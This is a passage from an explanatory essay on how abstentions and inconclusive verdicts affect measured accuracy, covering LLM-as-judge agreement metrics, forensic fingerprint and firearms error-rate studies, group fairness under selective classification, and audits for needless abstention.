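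The new measures need no extra computing, but people may take longer to provide response sets. According to the guide, ticking both boxes on a yes/no question could even be quicker than struggling to choose one, while tasks with many options would probably take more thought. The researchers haven't measured either effect. They argue that quick, somewhat careless response sets are still good enough for choosing between judges, because the errors are all in the human ratings and affect every judge's score in the same way. Careless ratings would still distort an estimate of how good the chosen judge is.

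Response sets can also mislead when raters lack knowledge. A labeler who can't follow a proof may tick both "correct" and "incorrect", which makes both answers look reasonable in the data. Payment may not help much, since the rule by Shah, Zhou and Peres for ticking several answers assumes that only one is right. A separate "cannot assess" box would let labelers report that they don't know, but the developer would have to decide how to score it.

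### Three ways to count an abstention

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle "cannot assess" when comparing a judge with people, and illustrate them with 100 verdicts on whether a response meets a criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
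| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A developer can exclude every case on which either the judge or the person abstained. That leaves 70 cases, and the two agree on 50 of them, or 71%.

Another option is to count every abstention as "unmet". The two sides then agree on "met" in 30 cases and on "unmet" in 40, so their agreement is 70%. Those 40 include ten cases where both abstained and another ten where one side abstained and the other answered "unmet".

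Finally, the developer can treat "cannot assess" as a third answer that the judge should match. The two sides then agree on 30 + 20 + 10 cases, or 60%.

| Treatment | Cases counted | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 71% | 0.42 | How reliable is the judge when both sides give a verdict? |
| Count as "unmet" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 | How often would they agree if anything short of "met" failed? |
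| Third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 | How often do they respond in the same way? |

All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "71% agreement" can't tell that it leaves out 30 of the 100 cases.

Exclusion gives a fair picture of all the cases only if abstaining is unrelated to how the cases would have been judged. In the example, nobody knows what the two sides would have answered on the 30 excluded cases if forced to choose. Overall agreement would be 80% if they agreed on all 30 and 50% if they agreed on none. The 71% is probably too high for the whole set if people and judges abstain on the harder cases.

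A weaker condition can be enough if the developer can see what leads to abstention. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of 100 long essays and 90% of 100 short ones, or 75% overall. It abstains on 40 of the long essays and 10 of the short ones, regardless of whether it would have been right. Its accuracy on the remaining 150 is 78%, which is too high because fewer of them are long. The developer can calculate accuracy separately for each length and average the two, which gives the correct 75%. But if the 40 long essays it abstains on are the ones it would have got wrong, the same correction gives 95%. The developer can't tell from the decided cases alone which of these happened.

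It is also somewhat unclear what exclusion is meant to estimate. When someone abstains because both answers are reasonable, their latent verdict (the one they would have given if forced to choose) depends on the same arbitrary habit as in the toxicity example. Making everyone choose would fill in the 30 missing cases, but the new verdicts would partly reflect how people and judges pick when they are torn.

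Counting abstentions as "unmet" makes sense when a system acts only on "met", for example by awarding a point. In other settings it introduces a bias whose direction depends on the criterion. Abstaining counts against the response if the criterion is "cites a source", but in its favour if the criterion is "contains a factual error". Counting abstentions this way also treats a judge that says it can't assess a case the same as one that answers "unmet" without good reason.

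Keeping three answers preserves that difference, but it counts a shared abstention as a success. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that LLM judges and people tend to abstain for different reasons. If so, some of the ten shared abstentions in the table may be coincidences.

The developer also has to decide how heavily to penalize confusing "cannot assess" with a verdict. Suppose one judge confuses "met" and "unmet" 20 times, while another makes 30 errors that all involve "cannot assess". If every error counts equally, the first judge scores better. A common alternative places "cannot assess" halfway between the two verdicts and squares the distances, so confusing it with either verdict counts as a quarter of an error. The second judge's 30 errors then count as 7.5, and it scores much better than the first.

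Response sets allow a fourth treatment, which Rao and Callison-Burch don't consider. If people abstained because both answers were reasonable, either verdict from the judge would be acceptable in those cases. Of the judge's 80 verdicts, 50 matched a person's verdict and ten were on cases where the person abstained, so 60, or 75%, would count as acceptable. That score would be far too generous if people had abstained for lack of evidence.

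### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators handle these choices. They classed 11 as mainly about graded scores, seven about comparisons between responses and three about yes/no verdicts. The other three involved panels of judges or several kinds of rating. They found that researchers sometimes exclude ties, refusals, invalid outputs and "insufficient information" answers, sometimes convert them into ordinary labels, and almost never present this as a deliberate choice. The evaluation system RAGAS includes "insufficient information" in its prompts, but its developers didn't analyse those answers as abstentions. The study that introduced the MT-Bench benchmark, however, reported agreement both with and without ties.

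The audit is useful but informal. Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim to have surveyed the field comprehensively, and they don't say how many of the 24 papers used each treatment.

They also warn against reporting several correlation coefficients for yes/no verdicts. Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are always identical for such verdicts, so reporting all three makes one piece of evidence look like three. This is true, but their table of 24 papers contains no clear example of the mistake. Most papers with several coefficients used graded scores, for which the coefficients differ. Adding "cannot assess" as a third value also makes them differ, and the results then depend on which number the researcher assigns to an abstention.

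Rao and Callison-Burch end with an 11-item checklist. The items that matter most for uncertain cases are:

- Say what kind of answer the judge gives, and how the analysis treats abstentions, ties and invalid outputs.
- Report how often each of these occurs. A sudden change in the abstention rate can be an early sign that a prompt has become unreliable or that the cases have changed.
- If the analysis excludes abstentions, report coverage next to accuracy, and check whether the judge abstains more on some kinds of case than on others.
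- If "cannot assess" counts as a third answer, state how heavily each kind of disagreement weighs.
- Say whether the figure pools all verdicts or averages over criteria. If a judge is right on 95% of 900 verdicts for an easy criterion and 55% of 100 for a hard one, its pooled accuracy is 91% but its average is 75%.

They also recommend calculating margins of error by resampling whole responses instead of individual verdicts. When a judge misreads a response, it may get several criteria wrong at once, and treating those errors as independent makes the result look more precise than it is.

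The checklist also includes the full table of counts, or at least two figures that show which way the judge errs. Suppose people find that 50 of 100 responses meet a criterion. A strict judge passes only 30 of those 50 and none of the others. A lenient judge passes all 50, but also 20 that fail the criterion. Both have an accuracy of 80%, a kappa of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.65 with the people's verdicts. The counts show the difference, and a developer who wants to block bad responses would choose the strict judge. With abstentions, readers who disagree with the researcher's choice of treatment can use a table of nine counts like the one above to calculate agreement under any of the others.

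## Can the option to abstain hide errors?

A person or model can avoid any recorded errors by abstaining from every case they might get wrong. Courts face this problem because forensic examiners may abstain. An examiner compares a fingerprint or bullet from a crime scene with one from a known source and answers "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". Since a 1993 US Supreme Court ruling, judges may consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit such evidence, but researchers disagree about how "inconclusive" answers should affect that rate.

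### One set of verdicts, three error rates

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 fingerprint examiners in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, assigning each 80 pairs of prints from different people and 20 from the same finger. On pairs from different people, only 0.2% of answers were false identifications, and one examiner made most of those. But 12.9% were "inconclusive", and in another 17.2% the examiner dismissed the crime-scene print as having no value for comparison. On pairs from the same finger, 4.2% were false exclusions, 17.5% "inconclusive" and 15.8% "no value", so across both kinds of pair, examiners reached no verdict on roughly three in ten comparisons.

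Firearms examiners abstain even more often. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. They chose guns and ammunition to make the comparisons difficult. The counts for bullets, excluding the few that examiners called unsuitable, were as follows.

| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
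|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |

The error rate depends on what one does with the middle column.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Leave out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Count as errors | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues report figures close to the first row. Whether inconclusives are counted or left out matters less when examiners rarely abstain. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) calculates that leaving them out of a handwriting study with about 15% inconclusives raises the false positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), the handwriting researchers object to the claim that they had counted inconclusives as correct, pointing out that an inconclusive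 also doesn't count towards an examiner's rate of correct verdicts.

Leaving inconclusive verdicts out of an error rate can produce absurd results. Some firearms examiners never exclude a bullet on the basis of fine marks alone, sometimes because their laboratory forbids it. When they compare bullets from two guns of the same model, the only definite verdict they can give is a false identification. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) show that these examiners' error rate on different-gun pairs is 0.4% if inconclusives count as correct and 100% if they are left out.

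The bullet data also allow a rough estimate of error rates under forced choice, because examiners who answered "inconclusive" recorded which way the evidence leaned. On the different-gun pairs, 745 inconclusives leaned towards exclusion, 268 towards identification and 848 neither way. If the examiners had followed these leanings and tossed a coin when there was none, they would have made about 712 false identifications instead of 20, an error rate of 25%. On same-gun pairs, the error rate would have been about 10%. These error rates are a strong argument for letting examiners decline, since a false identification can help to convict an innocent person. They also mean that a court can learn very little from the 0.7% figure about how well examiners can tell two guns apart.

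### Poor evidence or cautious examiners?

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) trace the dispute through eight earlier papers. Dror and Scurich, who were among the critics, argued in 2020 that an inconclusive should count as an error if the evidence was good enough for a verdict. They proposed letting a panel of experts, or the consensus of examiners in a study, determine which items had good enough evidence. Dror and Langenburg had already warned that examiners could use "inconclusive" to avoid difficult decisions.

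Some examiners decline far more often than others. Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. Individual examiners reached a definite verdict on between 7% and 96% of the pairs from different sources, though each saw only about 33 of these, so chance explains part of the range. One examiner would look excellent judged by error rate alone, having made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of the different-source pairs and identified only 16% of the same-source ones.

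However, the majority isn't always a good standard. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

Defenders of abstention say that damaged or poorly marked evidence often can't support a conclusion, and that examiners should then say so instead of guessing. Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, adds that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so the truth can't contradict the report. Calling it an error requires first deciding what the examiner should have said, which is a value judgment.

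A commercial test in 2023 supports the defenders' concern about guessing. In the test, described by Scurich and Albright (2026) in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a gun that had fired none of them. One bullet was easy to exclude. On the other three, 48% of the answers were "inconclusive" and 19% were false identifications, so 37% of the definite answers were wrong. The examiners' professional association investigated and found that some examiners had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusives. Scurich and Albright still want tests to score every answer, including inconclusives, because otherwise nobody can tell good examiners from cautious ones.

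*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a study in which handwriting professionals were right on 73% of trials, inconclusive on 23% and wrong on 4%. Novices were right on 80%, inconclusive on 8% and wrong on 12%. If the novices had declined another 15% of the trials, and would have been right on about half of those, they would have matched the professionals. But they might not have been able to identify those trials, and recognising when one is guessing may be a large part of expertise. Requiring a choice on every trial, as in psychophysics, would show whether the professionals are also better at comparing handwriting.

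Luby and Kadane try to separate the examiners' caution from the difficulty of the items. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four items, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners declined everything and the other six declined nothing, the inconclusives reflect the examiners. If all eight declined the same item and nothing else, they reflect the item. Real data fall somewhere in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much inconclusive rates vary between examiners and between items, and attribute to the examiners a share of

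examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

They then add that share of the inconclusives to the errors and call the result a "failure rate". The table adjusts this calculation for examiners having seen different items. The bullet rows cover only examiners who were willing to exclude on fine marks.

| Test pairs | Error rate, inconclusives counted as correct | Share of inconclusives due to examiners | Failure rate |
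|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |

By this calculation, poor prints explain most of the inconclusives in the fingerprint study (Ulery and colleagues' data), while differences between examiners explain most of those for bullets fired from different guns. But the result depends on how much the items vary. If every item in a test were equally smudged, the formula would attribute all the inconclusives to the examiners, even if they differed only slightly in caution. The fingerprint study deliberately included prints of very different quality, while the bullets came from a few models of gun and one brand of ammunition, which may account for part of the contrast. Biedermann also questions whether a group of inconclusives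 can contain failures if no single inconclusive can be an error.

Swofford and colleagues avoid choosing a single rate and, like Rao and Callison-Burch, recommend publishing the full table of verdicts.

### Do examiners decline more when they know about the test?

Most studies of firearms examiners use volunteers who know that researchers will check their answers, which may change how they behave (Undark, 2026). In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022), 79 examiners estimated how often they reached each conclusion in real cases. The median estimate for inconclusives was 20%, compared with 46% in the test by Monson and colleagues, counting bullets and cartridge cases together.

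Most of that gap probably comes from the mix of cases. Two thirds of the test pairs came from different guns, and examiners called those pairs inconclusive more often. If 80% of pairs in real cases came from the same gun, about 29% would be inconclusive at the test's rates. Harder test materials, faulty memories or extra caution in tests could explain the rest.

Hidden tests suggest the opposite. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examiners answered "inconclusive" on 31% of same-gun comparisons and 74% of different-gun ones, compared with 22% and 58% for the volunteers in the open test. The examiners who didn't know about the test therefore answered "inconclusive" more often, although the two groups examined different evidence under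 different laboratory rules.

The Houston examiners gave no wrong verdicts, but they gave only 37 definite verdicts on different-gun pairs. Even if 8% of such verdicts were wrong in the long run, seeing no errors in 37 would not be very surprising.

Missing answers can also hide errors. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, argues in *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* that flawed designs and analyses probably make published error rates too low. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest in the firearms study, 83 never took part. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that participants in the 2025 fingerprint study couldn't skip or reorder pairs, which stopped them from choosing only easy ones. But they could stop early, and nearly 1,100 of the assigned different-source comparisons are missing. The study found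 about 23 false identifications, so an error rate of 2% on the missing comparisons would have nearly doubled the total.

Luby and Kadane describe US Food and Drug Administration guidance for diagnostic tests with inconclusive results, which amounts to reporting a range of error rates. The lower limit is the error rate if inconclusives are counted as correct, and the upper limit is the rate if they are counted as wrong. For bullets from different guns, the range runs from 0.7% to 66%. That is too wide to be much use to a court, but it shows how much the error rate depends on how inconclusives are counted.

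### When abstention helps some groups more than others

Abstention can leave some people worse served even when it reduces a judge's average error rate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that withholding a model's low-confidence predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

Suppose an LLM judge checks 1,000 comments for insults, and 100 of them come from a community whose members use a certain slur among friends. The judge has learned from other people's comments that the slur signals an insult, so it is often confident and wrong about this community's comments. The table shows what happens when the judge abstains on its least confident cases.

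| Comments | Accuracy on all | Coverage | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users (900) | 90% | 67% | 98% |
| The community (100) | 65% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone (1,000) | 87.5% | 65% | 95% |

Abstaining raises average accuracy by more than seven percentage points but widens the gap between the groups from 25 points to 38. On most users' comments, the judge's errors are mainly low-confidence, so declining removes them. On the community's comments, many errors are high-confidence, and the judge would have been right on 70% of the 50 cases it declines. A stricter threshold for the community wouldn't fix this, because the judge's confidence is misleading there.

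Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well if a model is equally accurate for every group before it declines any cases. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that they pursued equal accuracy with group distributionally robust optimization, a training method that focuses on the group with the worst results. They left for later work the drawbacks of abstention and the fairness of declining more cases from one group than another.

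### What happens to an undecided case

A case without a verdict still has an outcome. If undecided comments stay online, an abstention has the same effect as a verdict of "harmless", but it is never counted among the judge's errors. If the platform hides them, the effect is the same as a verdict of "insult" until someone reviews them. In the example, hiding them delays half of the community's comments and a third of everyone else's. If a developer drops undecided cases from a training set, the community's share of the data falls from 10% to 7.7%.

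Treating an inconclusive as no evidence may harm a criminal defendant. In the bullet data, inconclusives were 3.2 times as common on different-gun pairs as on same-gun pairs, so they are evidence against a match. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a test of 228 firearms examiners, reaches the same conclusion. Laboratory rules can make the harm worse. In the survey by Scurich and colleagues, examiners whose laboratories don't let them exclude guns of the same general type reported a median of 40% inconclusives, twice the figure for other examiners. But the direction varies by field. Luby and Kadane found that examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study were 2.2 times as likely to give no verdict on same-source pairs as on different-source pairs.

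Sending declined cases to people solves the problem only if there are enough reviewers. Suppose the judge declines 350 comments a day and the reviewers can handle 300. After 30 days, 1,500 comments are waiting, and a new one waits five days. The reviewers may then start to rush, or the platform may apply its default outcome without a review. Declined cases are also harder than average for people, as Jung and colleagues found with the pairs that their LLM judges declined.

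Reviewers may also decide differently if they know that a model declined the case. Forensic checking provides some indirect evidence. In most laboratories, a second examiner verifies at least some verdicts. About 95% of the examiners surveyed by Scurich and colleagues said that the second examiner rarely or never disagreed with them. Yet Ulery and colleagues found that independent examiners who didn't know the first answer would have caught every false identification in their study and most of the false exclusions. Scurich and Albright argue that people who know the first verdict tend to confirm it. (The comparison is loose, because routine cases may be easier than the test pairs.)

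A reviewer who sees the note "the model could not decide" might conclude that the case is a toss-up, or might look more closely. A platform could find out by showing the note to a random half of its reviewers and comparing their accuracy with that of the other half.

### Checks that make misuse visible

The simplest check is to compare abstention rates between judges and between groups of cases. Judges should receive cases at random, so that a high rate doesn't just reflect a difficult batch. Even then, if labelers decline 29% of cases on average, one who has seen only 33 cases could reach 45% by chance. A persistently high rate is a reason to investigate, but it may reflect limited skill rather than a wish to avoid work. In the 2011 fingerprint study, certified examiners gave more verdicts than uncertified ones without being significantly less accurate.

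A sudden change in a judge's abstention rate can also mean the judge's standard has shifted. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that examiners may require less evidence for an identification when they think the rest of the case against a suspect is strong. It also notes that little is known about how examiners set their standards in real casework.

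Hidden test items with known answers help separate justified abstentions from needless ones. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes Houston's program, which covers six forensic disciplines. Its firearms tests include some items too damaged to compare, and a manager assesses the evidence beforehand. A labeling project should also mix clear cases with ones where "can't tell" is the right answer, because a test with only clear cases would reward guessing.

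Such tests require many items. Houston's 51 firearms cases come to fewer than five for each of its 11 examiners. A project needs about 200 test items per labeler to have an 80% chance of detecting that one labeler declines 20% of them and another 10%. That is feasible for short labeling tasks, even if it isn't for bullet comparisons. Hidden items can't help much with cases like the necklace pair, which have no right answer to check against.

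A project can also take a random sample of abstentions and have other people judge those cases without the option to decline. If they judge 90% of one labeler's abstentions correctly but only 60% of another's, the first labeler is probably declining too many cases that people can judge. Having the original labelers answer those cases too would show how much they knew when they declined. With a sample of 100 cases, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, far narrower than the 0.7% to 66% range for the bullets.

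The people who re-judge these cases shouldn't know which ones were abstentions. Ulery and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of decision for blind checks of fingerprints, and the same approach works here. Including decided cases also catches errors that an audit of abstentions alone would miss. In the slur example, the judge does most harm to the community through its confident verdicts.
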